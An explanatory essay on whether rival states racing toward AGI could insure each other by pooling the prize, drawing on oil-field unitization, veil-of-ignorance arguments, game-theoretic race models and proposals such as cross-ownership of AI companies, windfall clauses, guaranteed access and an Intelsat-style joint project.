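Oil firms found it easier to agree before anyone knew where the oil was. Firms exploring federal land shared costs and revenues in proportion to the acreage they leased, and since no firm could tell whether this formula favoured it, they could concentrate on the joint gain. Once drilling began, firms had different information, because each well revealed only the rock around it, and mainly to the firm that had drilled it. Engineers also interpreted the same evidence differently. On the Prentice field in Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed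 by 60 to 100%, which helped to delay agreement for nine years.

A firm that thought the formula undervalued its lease could refuse to join, expecting later production to prove it right. The most productive leases had the most uncertain values, so their owners were the most likely to hold out. Side payments rarely solved the problem because every firm had a reason to claim that its private information was favourable. Forethought's side payment to the leader has the same weakness, because it works only if both powers agree on how strong the leader is.

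Firms on the Slaughter oil field in Texas never agreed to run it as a single unit and eventually divided it into 28 areas. To stop oil from crossing the boundaries, they drilled 427 injection wells that they did not need for production, at a total cost of about $156 million.

When firms agreed without being compelled to, they usually did so late. As a field emptied, evidence accumulated, the firms' estimates converged and the formula became easier to settle, but much of the waste had already happened. Firms could still agree late because those with different leases could still save money by working together. States in a race for AGI may not get a later chance to insure each other if they miss the early one.

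The oil fields are also an imperfect test of the demand for insurance. The units did not fully protect owners against bad luck, because on federal land a firm whose lease lay outside the proven part of a field received no revenue unless someone found oil there. The units appealed to owners mainly because they raised output and lowered costs, which resembles the benefit of a safer race more than that of a guaranteed share.

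Firms may have had other reasons to refuse. Mohan and Goorha argue in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* that unitization does not always increase the total gain. Contracts leave gaps, and a shared resource may go underused when several owners can block each other's decisions. A pool that gave every member a veto could have the same problem.

### A partial veil of ignorance

Libecap and Wiggins describe the federal agreements as deals made behind a "veil of ignorance", a phrase associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In a thought experiment he published in 1971, people choose the rules of their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Rawls argued that they would choose the rules that do most for whoever ends up worst off. Harsanyi had used a similar device in 1955, but he concluded that people would choose the arrangement with the highest weighted sum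 of everyone's utilities, because they try to maximise their expected utility and each could turn out to be anyone.

For two powers with the same logarithmic utility and a fixed prize, Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches both favour an even split. They can disagree when splitting evenly makes the total much smaller. Suppose the powers could have 5,000 units each, or an arrangement that gives one of them 30,000 and the other 4,500. Harsanyi's reasoning favours the unequal arrangement because one power gains more utility than the other loses. Rawls's reasoning favours the equal one because it gives the worse-off power 500 more units.

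Forethought suggests that early deals over AGI would have some of the appeal of these thought experiments. While the odds are close to even, each power has to consider how the terms would treat it if it lost. Once one is clearly ahead, bargaining power shapes the terms more. For example, the Nash bargaining solution gives a strong favourite most of the prize, whereas someone who did not know which power they were would split it evenly.

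But the veil of ignorance over the AGI race is thin, because the United States and China know who they are, how many chips they have and roughly how good their models are. Economists and philosophers also dispute whether Harsanyi's result supports maximising total welfare, since that requires comparing one party's utility with another's. And Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined a choice that took everyone's position into account. Two governments dividing the prize between themselves would have no reason to consider how the terms affected people in the rest of the world, because neither government could end up in those people's position.

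### Signing before anyone understands the terms

The main objection to early deals is that the same uncertainty that makes insurance valuable makes it hard for the parties to know what they are signing. Forethought distinguishes two kinds of regret. A power that wins the race and has to hand over half the prize may wish it had never signed, but the deal could still have been sensible at the time, like fire insurance on a house that never burned. It is more troubling if a power later realises that its reasoning was bad from the start. For example, a government might give up a claim to resources in space because it cannot imagine a use for them, and its successors might think of many.

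Russia's privatisation in the 1990s illustrates the danger. The government gave citizens equal numbers of vouchers for shares in the national wealth. Most people knew little about stock markets and were struggling with hyperinflation, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. If a government traded away part of its citizens' future, they might understand the bargain no better than the Russians did, and they would not even have made the decision themselves.

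Refusing to sign can also close off options. If the race has a single winner, that winner can impose its choices on everyone else, and its leaders may understand the consequences no better than they do today. A pool leaves at least two powers able to try different things and correct each other's mistakes. The objection therefore counts more against permanent, detailed terms than against sharing itself.

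Expiry dates would limit how long a mistake could last. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. Forethought suggests that an AGI deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years. But whichever power is stronger when the term ends can dictate the next agreement, so a temporary deal insures its members much less than a permanent one. Both powers might also race to strengthen their positions as the date approached, and the deal could collapse early.

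A cap would limit how much a party could commit. For deals between individuals, Forethought mentions a limit of 10% of a person's eventual claim on future resources. Suppose two powers with even odds adopted the same limit, each pooling a tenth of whatever it ended up with, and split the pool equally. The winner would have about 9,500 units and the loser about 500. With logarithmic utility, each power would value this arrangement at about 2,180 units, compared with 100 for racing and 5,000 for an even split of everything. The capped deal therefore provides about 42% of the gain from an even split, and the proportion is the same with square-root utility. That is a large proportion for sharing only a tenth of the prize, and it arises because the first few hundred units matter most to the loser. But 5% of the prize might not be enough to keep the loser safe from a rival with 95%.

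A voiding clause would let the parties cancel a deal that proved misconceived. Courts can already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, or whose terms are grossly unfair, but poor judgement alone is not enough. Forethought proposes wider grounds for cancelling deals over future resources, and suggests that the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide whether they had reasoned badly. It would be hard to tell a real mistake from the regret of a party that has to hand over resources. The winner of the race would have an enormous incentive to claim that it had misunderstood the terms, and it might also control the AI model meant to judge that claim.

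## Whether sharing the prize slows the race

If a pool made the race for AGI safer, even states that do not mind risk would gain from joining it, as the earlier example with a chance of ruin showed. The extra safety was an assumption in that example. One reason to expect it is that a guaranteed share lowers the reward for arriving first, as well as insuring the loser.

Suppose two states compete for a prize of 100 units, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by cutting its safety tests short. If the winner takes everything, the shortcut is worth 10 units on average. If the loser receives 40 units and the winner keeps 60, winning is worth only 20 units more than losing, so the same shortcut is worth 2. A state that expects the added danger to do it 5 units of harm would take the shortcut in the first case and refuse it in the second, even if it is indifferent to risk.

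This reasoning goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013 report, 2016 journal article), one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". In a version with two teams, neither of which knows its own or its rival's capability, the chance of disaster is 50% when *e* is 1 and zero when *e* is 0.5. The paper proposes reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. A contract could have the same effect. If the loser has a claim to a third of the prize, it gets half as much as the winner, which corresponds to an *e* of 0.5.

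### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter anyone

The most detailed argument for sharing as a brake comes from Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025 and that Tan revised in May. Two identical, risk-neutral players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the players divide a prize worth *V*, of which the second mover gets a fraction *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

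First mover: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Second mover: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines because it strikes both players, whoever causes it. In a race, each player deploys as soon as going first is worth as much as going second. When the two payoffs are equal, the terms with *D* cancel, which leaves

*V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

If *I* is 1, the chance of safety is 50% and the winner takes everything, the players deploy once the prize is worth 2 units. This threshold is the same whether each player would lose 10 units or 10 million in a catastrophe.

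Deploying has a positive expected payoff only above a second threshold:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π)

With *D* at 10, that is 12 units. Tan calls the range between the thresholds, here 2 to 12, the "suicide region". When the prize is worth 10 units, a player loses 1 unit on average by deploying, but 5 by letting the rival deploy. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, since they would then lose nothing, but neither expects the other to wait. If *D* were 100, the region would stretch from 2 to 102. Tan therefore doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, since it would only persuade the players that *D* is larger than they had thought.

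A different model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports part of this. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Sharing raises the trigger because it narrows the gap between first and second place. Throughout the table, *I* is 1, the chance of safety is 50% and *D* is 10.

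| Second mover's share | Prize value that triggers deployment | Prize value at which the first mover breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 12 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 10 | 20 |
| 45.5% | 22 | 22 |

A quarter share doubles the trigger, yet it also widens the suicide region slightly, from 10 units to 12, because a first mover that keeps less needs a larger prize to break even. A better yardstick is 22 units, the value at which the two players break even together, counting the damage to both. The trigger reaches it only at a share of 5/11, or about 45%, and there the region closes. Tan's general formula for this share is

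*S* = (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

The smallest share that closes the region is 25% when *D* is 1 and 49.5% when *D* is 100, so the worse the possible catastrophe, the closer the players must come to an even split. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) calculates the reverse, the largest catastrophe that a given share can deal with. In this example, a 25% share closes the region only if *D* is 1 or less, and a 40% share only if *D* is 4 or less.

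These figures hold safety fixed, but Tan assumes that it improves with time spent on research, so delay itself makes deployment safer. Suppose the prize starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, while the chance of catastrophe starts at 100% and halves every year. Without sharing, the players deploy after one year, with a 50% chance of catastrophe. With a 25% share they wait 1.6 years and the chance falls to 33%, and with a 40% share they wait 2.6 years and it falls to 17%. Each player expects to gain about 0.3 units with a 40% share, compared with an expected loss of 5 without sharing. Even two risk-neutral players, who place no value on insurance, would therefore sign such a deal.

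### How far the result extends

In Tan's model, whichever player moves second gets a fraction *S*, so each player's fraction still depends on who wins. Each member of a pool instead receives a fixed fraction whoever wins. Going first then earns a member nothing extra and reduces its payoff by *I*, so in Tan's model no member has a reason to hurry, whether they split the prize 50–50 or 90–10.

A pool that divides the prize very unequally can still lead to early deployment. With the numbers above, a member entitled to 90% of the prize would profit from deploying once the prize was worth 13.3 units, although the two members together would break even only at 22. That member would receive 90% of the gain but bear only half of the damage. If a strong favourite insists on most of the prize, the pool is therefore less effective as a safety measure.

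Tan also assumes that the winner will hand over the promised share. If the loser had only an even chance of receiving a 40% share, risk-neutral players would value it the same as a certain 20%, and the trigger would drop from 10 units to 3.3. The trigger would also be 3.3 for both players if only one promised the other 40%, because that player would gain less by winning and its rival would lose less by losing.

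The players in the basic model are also identical, but real competitors may each think they are more careful than their rivals. Tan calls the resulting motive the "saviour premium". If a player gives itself a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival only 40%, letting the rival go first raises the chance of a 10-unit loss by 10 percentage points. The added expected loss is 1 unit, which equals the cost of deploying, so a player in a winner-takes-all race would deploy for any prize, however small. It would still do so if the prize were split equally, because half a prize is also worth more if the safer player is in charge. Tan gives examples of AI company leaders who have justified racing this way.

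Sharing could be combined with penalties. Tan considers making the first mover liable for deploying an unsafe system and requiring a deposit in advance to back that liability. In a winner-takes-all race the deposit would have to be twice *D*, here 20 units, and Tan concedes that nobody could deposit enough to match the harm of global ruin. By the same formulas, a 25% share would reduce the required deposit to 9 units. A moderate share combined with a moderate deposit might therefore be more realistic than either measure alone.

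### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Tan's model shows when players deploy AI, but not how fast they develop it before that. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies the pace of three competing labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what fraction of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

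In the main scenario, the labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. Under that rule, they would accept another month of delay if it cut the accumulated hazard by 0.25%. A racing lab would require a cut of 8.3% to accept the same delay, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize.

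To measure how much the contest matters, Gan removes it by giving each lab a one-in-three chance of the prize no matter when it finishes. The labs then take 55 months, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. Gan does not model a pool, but an equal split would give risk-neutral labs the same incentives, because a third of the prize is worth as much to them as a one-in-three chance at all of it. Partial sharing would also help. In a variant where a head start matters half as much, the labs take 29 months and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. They would behave the same way if they shared half of the prize equally and left the other half to the winner.

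The labs hurry both because they want to win the contest and because each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, since the other two labs bear the rest. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to everything it gains from speed, including better odds of winning. How much of the hurry Gan attributes to the contest therefore depends on which cause is removed first.

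| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Part closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The larger figures apply to competitors that have done nothing else about the danger. Sharing the prize would add less if rules already held each competitor responsible for all the danger it created.

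The inputs are illustrative, mostly taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chooses a value for how strongly labs respond to the prize that makes them race at the assumed speed, rather than observing it. If the chance of catastrophe at that speed is below about 12%, impatience and disregard for the others' losses are enough to explain the race, even without a contest for the prize. States may also care more than companies about coming first. The model therefore gives better support for the direction of the effect than for its size.

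Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal safety controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an oversight committee on the board. It does not limit speed or change the prize, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits could still make the labs safer. But if all the labs raised the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by putting 75% into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would drop only to 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would reduce it to 4%.

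### When fear alone restrains the racers

Several other models reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Tan's: a bad enough shared catastrophe can restrain rivals without any sharing. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. A country that develops steadily while its rival accelerates has a probability *x* of winning, which is below one half. Mutual restraint is stable when

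*c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

Suppose winning is worth 100 units, losing is worth 10 and *x* is 20%. A country that accelerates alone gains 0.3 × 90 = 27 units, so restraint is stable if the shared cost is above 27. At a lower cost, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result for a moratorium on superintelligence. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. For two states that are level in a winner-take-all race, with little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is at least about 8.9 times as bad, each state would pause even if its rival kept racing.

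The other models disagree with Tan's because they make different assumptions about what happens when a player holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys instead and is just as likely to cause a catastrophe, so caution gives no protection. In the RAND model, two cautious countries avoid the shared cost *c*, so each has a reason to be cautious if it expects the other to be. A country that expects its rival to accelerate bears *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect its choice, just as *D* doesn't in Tan's model. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state reduces the danger even if it pauses alone, because it might still win and would then do so safely.

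Tan argues that the RAND report describes the choice before a race begins, whereas rivals already in a race expect each other to accelerate. But a race that has begun can still slow down if each side can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

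The two sides would still have to trust each other. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in the RAND model however large the shared harm, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they think others will. They argue that a technology powerful enough to defeat a great power's military would also threaten the state that lost control of it, so the usual case for racing undermines itself. They propose verifying restraint rather than sharing the prize.

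Sharing would make restraint easier to sustain in these models too. In the RAND example, a transfer of 30 units from winner to loser would reduce what a country gains by accelerating alone from 27 units to 9, so a much smaller danger would keep both countries cautious. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the winner gave up a third of the prize, the thresholds would drop from 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of the prize to about 0.2 and 2.6. Whether sharing is necessary therefore depends on the model, but a smaller gap between winning and losing helps in all of them.

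Sharing may matter most shortly before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Suppose the shared cost is 10 units, so that a country that accelerates alone expects to gain 17 when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, restraint is stable when steady development brings an advantage of about 2 units per round. If the chance is 50%, that advantage must be 17 units. A transfer of 30 units would make restraint stable in both cases, because accelerating alone would then bring in 9 units and cost 10.

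### How sharing could backfire

Insured states might leave developing AGI to each other. In Tan's model, the trigger becomes infinite when the players split the prize equally, because whoever deploys pays *I* and gains nothing extra. If the prize is worth 30 units, for instance, deploying is worth 1.5 units to a player, but waiting for the other to deploy is worth 2.5. Each could wait indefinitely for the other, and a state outside the pool might overtake them.

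The members could avoid this by sharing the costs as well. If they split both *I* and the prize equally, each receives half of the joint payoff, so each wants to deploy only once the prize is worth more than 22 units. In practice, most of the cost would be years of spending on research, chips and power stations, and states would have good reason to exaggerate it if others were paying half.

Members might also skimp on safety. Suppose the prize is worth 20 units, each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and further testing would make the system 10 percentage points more likely to be safe. The testing is worth 4 units to the two players together, but only 3 to a winner that keeps the whole prize and 2 to one that keeps half. If it costs 2.5 units, the winner would do the testing in an unshared race but not in a shared one. Sharing could also encourage testing, because testing takes time,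 and losing time matters less when there is little reward for coming first. Tan and Gan both treat safety effort as given, so their models do not show which effect would be stronger.

A pool may also leave states competing for control, which is harder to divide than income. Suppose a fifth of the prize is power that only the winner can hold. Even if the players split the rest equally, the loser gets no more than 40% of the total, and the trigger in Tan's example stays at 10 units. A state that cared mainly about control would keep racing, perhaps in secret, while its partners relaxed.

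Secrecy weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model as well. When a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. Monitoring would help, but Tan warns that a state that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a state that discovers it is behind still has a reason to wait.

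Kapelko points out that if members share chips or data, the prize becomes more valuable and reaches the trigger for deployment sooner, leaving less time for safety research. In Tan's example, where the second mover gets a 25% share, cooperation that doubled the value of the prize would cancel the delay unless the share rose to 37.5%. Kapelko suggests charging a fee on such cooperation to pay for safety research, but shows that the plan can fail if the research also makes AI more capable.

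Insurance usually makes people less careful because it pays for their losses. A pool cannot cover a catastrophe that strikes all its members, so they would have as much reason to fear one as before. But they would have no reason to count the harm to everyone else. If the rest of the world stood to lose another 20 units and gain nothing, AGI would be worth deploying only once the prize reached 42 units, but two states that shared all their gains and losses equally would deploy it at 22.

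## What a share would consist of

The calculations so far treat the prize as a number of units that a winner can hand over. The gains from AGI would be a mix of company profits, working AI systems, military strength and the power to decide what happens next. A state that loses the race could miss out on the income, go without the technology, become easier to attack, or have no say in how the winner uses AGI. Each proposal for sharing insures against only some of these losses.

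| Form of share | Income | Access | Security | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company shares | Yes, after the host's taxes | No | No | Only if the shares carry enough votes |
| Windfall clause | Only for the chosen recipients | No | No | No |
| Guaranteed access | Indirectly | Yes | Partly, if it includes defences | No |
| Joint project | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, in proportion to votes |
| Division of future resources | Eventually | No | Partly | Within each state's own part |

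### Shares in AI companies

The simplest way to own a share of the gains from AGI is to buy it in advance. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI under their host government's safety rules, while investors worldwide buy their shares. Foreign governments, including the host's rivals, could also invest, perhaps up to a limit such as 20% per country. Because the model relies on existing property law, it would be quicker to set up than a new treaty organisation.

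Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so if the United States nationalised AGI, the other 95.8% would own none of it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 for ownership of an American national project, even if all Americans had equal stakes, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's current ownership of company stock.

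Shares in AI companies insure a state only if it owns part of the company that eventually wins. Bostrom notes that investors can solve this by buying shares in every plausible contender. If two powers each bought 20% of the other's AI companies, they would pool a small part of their risk without negotiating a treaty.

Such stakes provide more insurance when the companies collect more of the prize. Suppose the prize is 10,000 units, of which 3,000 are the winning company's profits, and the host taxes profits at 21%, the current American rate. A rival with a 20% stake in the company receives 474 units, or less than 5% of the prize. With either logarithmic or square-root utility, two evenly matched powers with such stakes in each other's companies would still get about two fifths of the gain from an even split. This is roughly what they would gain from the earlier deal in which each pooled a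 tenth of its resources.

The other benefits of leading the race would not appear in a company's accounts. If AGI gave the host's armed forces an overwhelming advantage, a foreign shareholder would receive dividends but no protection. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict foreign sales of the best systems, and that a rival such as China might therefore continue its own AGI project even if it owned shares in American ones. At present, the model might make such projects less urgent but would not end them.

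Foreign shareholders would also need protection against expropriation. Bostrom suggests that the host country promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could keep some of its data centres and models abroad. It could also give several countries cryptographic keys, and set its data centres to run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. No country alone could shut them down, but two thirds of the group could do so together if the host broke its promises.

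Critics reply that the model assumes more respect for property than many governments show. China limits foreign investment and has considerable control over its companies, and even the United States may be unable to bind itself. Bostrom answers that this makes the model less likely to happen but no less desirable, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country's financial promises. The cryptographer Wei Dai objects that the model rewards the leaders and early investors of AI companies for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom responds that society does not currently tax people for increasing that risk, though the model is compatible with higher taxes. Others object that open investment would barely change the status quo and do nothing about misuse or rogue AI.

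The objection about property matters most for a pool between the United States and China. Each country would have to let its main rival own a large part of its leading companies and trust the rival's courts to protect its own stake there.

### What foreign shareholders own today

Some governments already own stakes in the leading American AI developers. Fortune (2026) lists state funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the backers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Singapore's fund, GIC (2026), announced in February that it and the investment firm Coatue had led a $30 billion funding round. Qatar's fund invested in that round, an earlier one and a later one, according to Zawya.

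The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX has also spread its investments, as Bostrom recommends, by backing Anthropic and two of its rivals, OpenAI and xAI (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) put Anthropic's value at just below $1.8 trillion after the first day of trading. MGX therefore held at least 1.1% of the company, but there is no sign that its stake was close to 20%.

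These holdings insure Abu Dhabi against backing the wrong American company, but not against China winning. They belong to small, rich states with little chance of winning the race themselves. China, which has much more to insure, is not on Fortune's list. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, already accuses Anthropic of a double standard for arguing that democracies must lead in AI while Abu Dhabi's monarchy owns part of the company. A large Chinese stake would presumably be much more controversial.

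Anthropic's share structure shows how little influence a claim on profits can bring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the structure set out in the company's October filing. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything and no claim on profits. The ordinary shares that the public can buy carry the other 49.9%. According to the filing, their holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that shareholders vote on.

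A state that bought 20% of the ordinary shares would have about 10% of this general vote, and the founders could outvote it and every other shareholder combined. The general vote also elects only three of the seven directors, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four.

Amazon and Google have even less say, although they own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic. Their shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. The founders' special share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their joint company for 90 days, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic in that case, so control would still not pass to the shareholders.

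Bostrom's model also allows profits to be separated from votes, although Bostrom would prefer both to be widespread. One illustration has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If a company issued 900, 90 and 10 of them respectively, a state with 200 of the one-vote shares would have 20% of the profits but 1.7% of the votes.

Contracts may bring more influence than shares. Zinner points out that Anthropic's suppliers have contractual rights that their shares do not give them, over matters such as unpaid rent and the release of financing. A state that supplied electricity or chips could negotiate the right to stop supplying them if the company broke the contract. That right would give the state less influence once the company could manage without the supplies.

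### Pledges to give away a windfall

The windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would commit AI developers to giving away part of any extreme profits. In an illustrative schedule, a company gives nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits reached 10% of world output would give away about 18% of them. Signing costs little today, because no company confidently expects such profits.

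A windfall clause can make a race safer as well as share the proceeds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the leader cuts back on safety to stay ahead. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing because both firms place some value on the causes that receive the pledged money.

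When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to 100%. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that chance is 40%. If the firms pledge half of the windfall to causes they value at 70% as much as their own winnings, effective enmity drops to about 0.29 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 68%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.58, even though it gives away half of its windfall.

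Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives anything up alone. A pool of states could set the same condition, so that no member joins before knowing whether the others will. They also find that firms often have more reason to join once they know who is ahead. The same knowledge makes a deal harder in Forethought's model, where the gain comes from insurance rather than, as in Bova and colleagues' model, from avoiding disaster.

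As insurance for states, the clause has two large gaps. First, the donations go to good causes, which may not include the countries that lose the race. If the company in the example divided its donation equally among everyone in the world, people in China would receive about 3% of its profits. Second, the clause binds the company but not its government. If the winning state took over the company and used its AI to dominate rivals, that state would have made no pledge to anyone.

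No leading developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. The closest recent steps are voluntary gifts. Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and that the company has put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the share price on November 20, that stock was worth about $75 billion. Unlike payments under a windfall clause, these gifts do not depend on extreme profits, but they give no state a claim either.

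Governments could collect a windfall themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed an American sovereign wealth fund in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Such a fund could insure a country's citizens against losing out to AI companies, but it would not insure the country against losing to another country.

### Guaranteed access to models and computing power

A state that received its share in money could not buy technology that the winner refused to sell. It might therefore want a guaranteed right to use the winner's AI models, or a fixed fraction of the winner's computing power.

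The winner could offer access in several ways. It could let another state use its models over the internet while monitoring their use. It could supply models one or more generations old, or models specialised for tasks such as medical research. It could also hand over the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that the other state could run the model independently.

The arrangements that are safest for the winner give the other state the least insurance. If the winner provides access to its AI over the internet, it can cut that access off at any time, even after the other state has come to depend on it. If it shares the model's weights, it cannot take them back, but it also cannot stop the recipient from removing the safeguards or using the model to design weapons. Some writers on AI benefit-sharing therefore distinguish benefits that leave the balance of power roughly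 unchanged from those that strengthen the recipient against the provider. A state that gave up a strong AI programme would probably demand the second kind.

The value of a guarantee also depends on how the share is defined. Suppose a state is guaranteed models that are two years old. If AI capabilities double every year, its models will always be a quarter as capable as the leader's. If progress speeds up and capabilities double every three months, the same two-year delay will leave it with models 1/256 as capable. A guaranteed fifth of all the winner's computing power does not shrink like this, because the recipient always has a quarter as much as the winner keeps. The recipient would still need good models to run on it, so it might ask for both.

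Access can also improve security. The winner might share defensive technology, such as protection against cyberattacks or early warning of a missile launch, while keeping its most powerful weapons to itself. This would be especially useful to a nuclear power that can still deter an attack but fears losing that ability. However, sharing defences would make rivals harder to attack and therefore harder to coerce, which is a drawback for the winner.

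### Owning the project together

A joint project could cover all four losses, because its members would own the technology and vote on its use. MacAskill and Hadshar suggested in 2025 that it could follow the example of Intelsat, the international consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. In January 2026, Forethought published a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI".

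Under the draft, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes. Eight other founders would hold 15% between them: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models outside the project, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy equity, but only countries could vote.

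The United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or whether to deploy it, would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could block any major decision but would need at least five partners to approve one. As further protection, half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could use them.

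A country could receive some benefits, but little control, without joining. If it stopped training frontier models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10%.

The package might still be too small for China. Half of the reserved equity would be divided equally among the eligible countries and half by population, giving China about 1% of the project. At even odds of winning the race, that would be just enough for a power with logarithmic utility, but one with square-root utility would demand 26%. Even if China bought all 23% on sale, it would have only about 24%. Forethought hopes China would join, but assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder.

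Intelsat shows that a dominant state can agree to a smaller role. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the American member, Comsat, held 61% of the investment and the votes. Under the permanent agreements, which came into force in 1973, each member's investment share was based on its use of the satellites. Votes on the board of governors were in proportion to investment shares, except that no member could cast more than 40%. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of how many votes they held. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the 1980s.

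But the United States needed partners to make the network useful, because an international call requires a ground station at each end, while the winner of an AGI race might not need any partners. Shares based on use would also be poor insurance, since the winner would probably use AGI the most and so receive most of the profits. A pool would therefore have to set its shares independently of use.

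Intelsat did not include the main rival of the United States. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing system, Intersputnik. Intelsat let allies share in a technology under American leadership, and Forethought's project would do the same unless China joined. Such an agreement could insure Japan or Germany against being left behind by the United States, but the race between the United States and China could continue.

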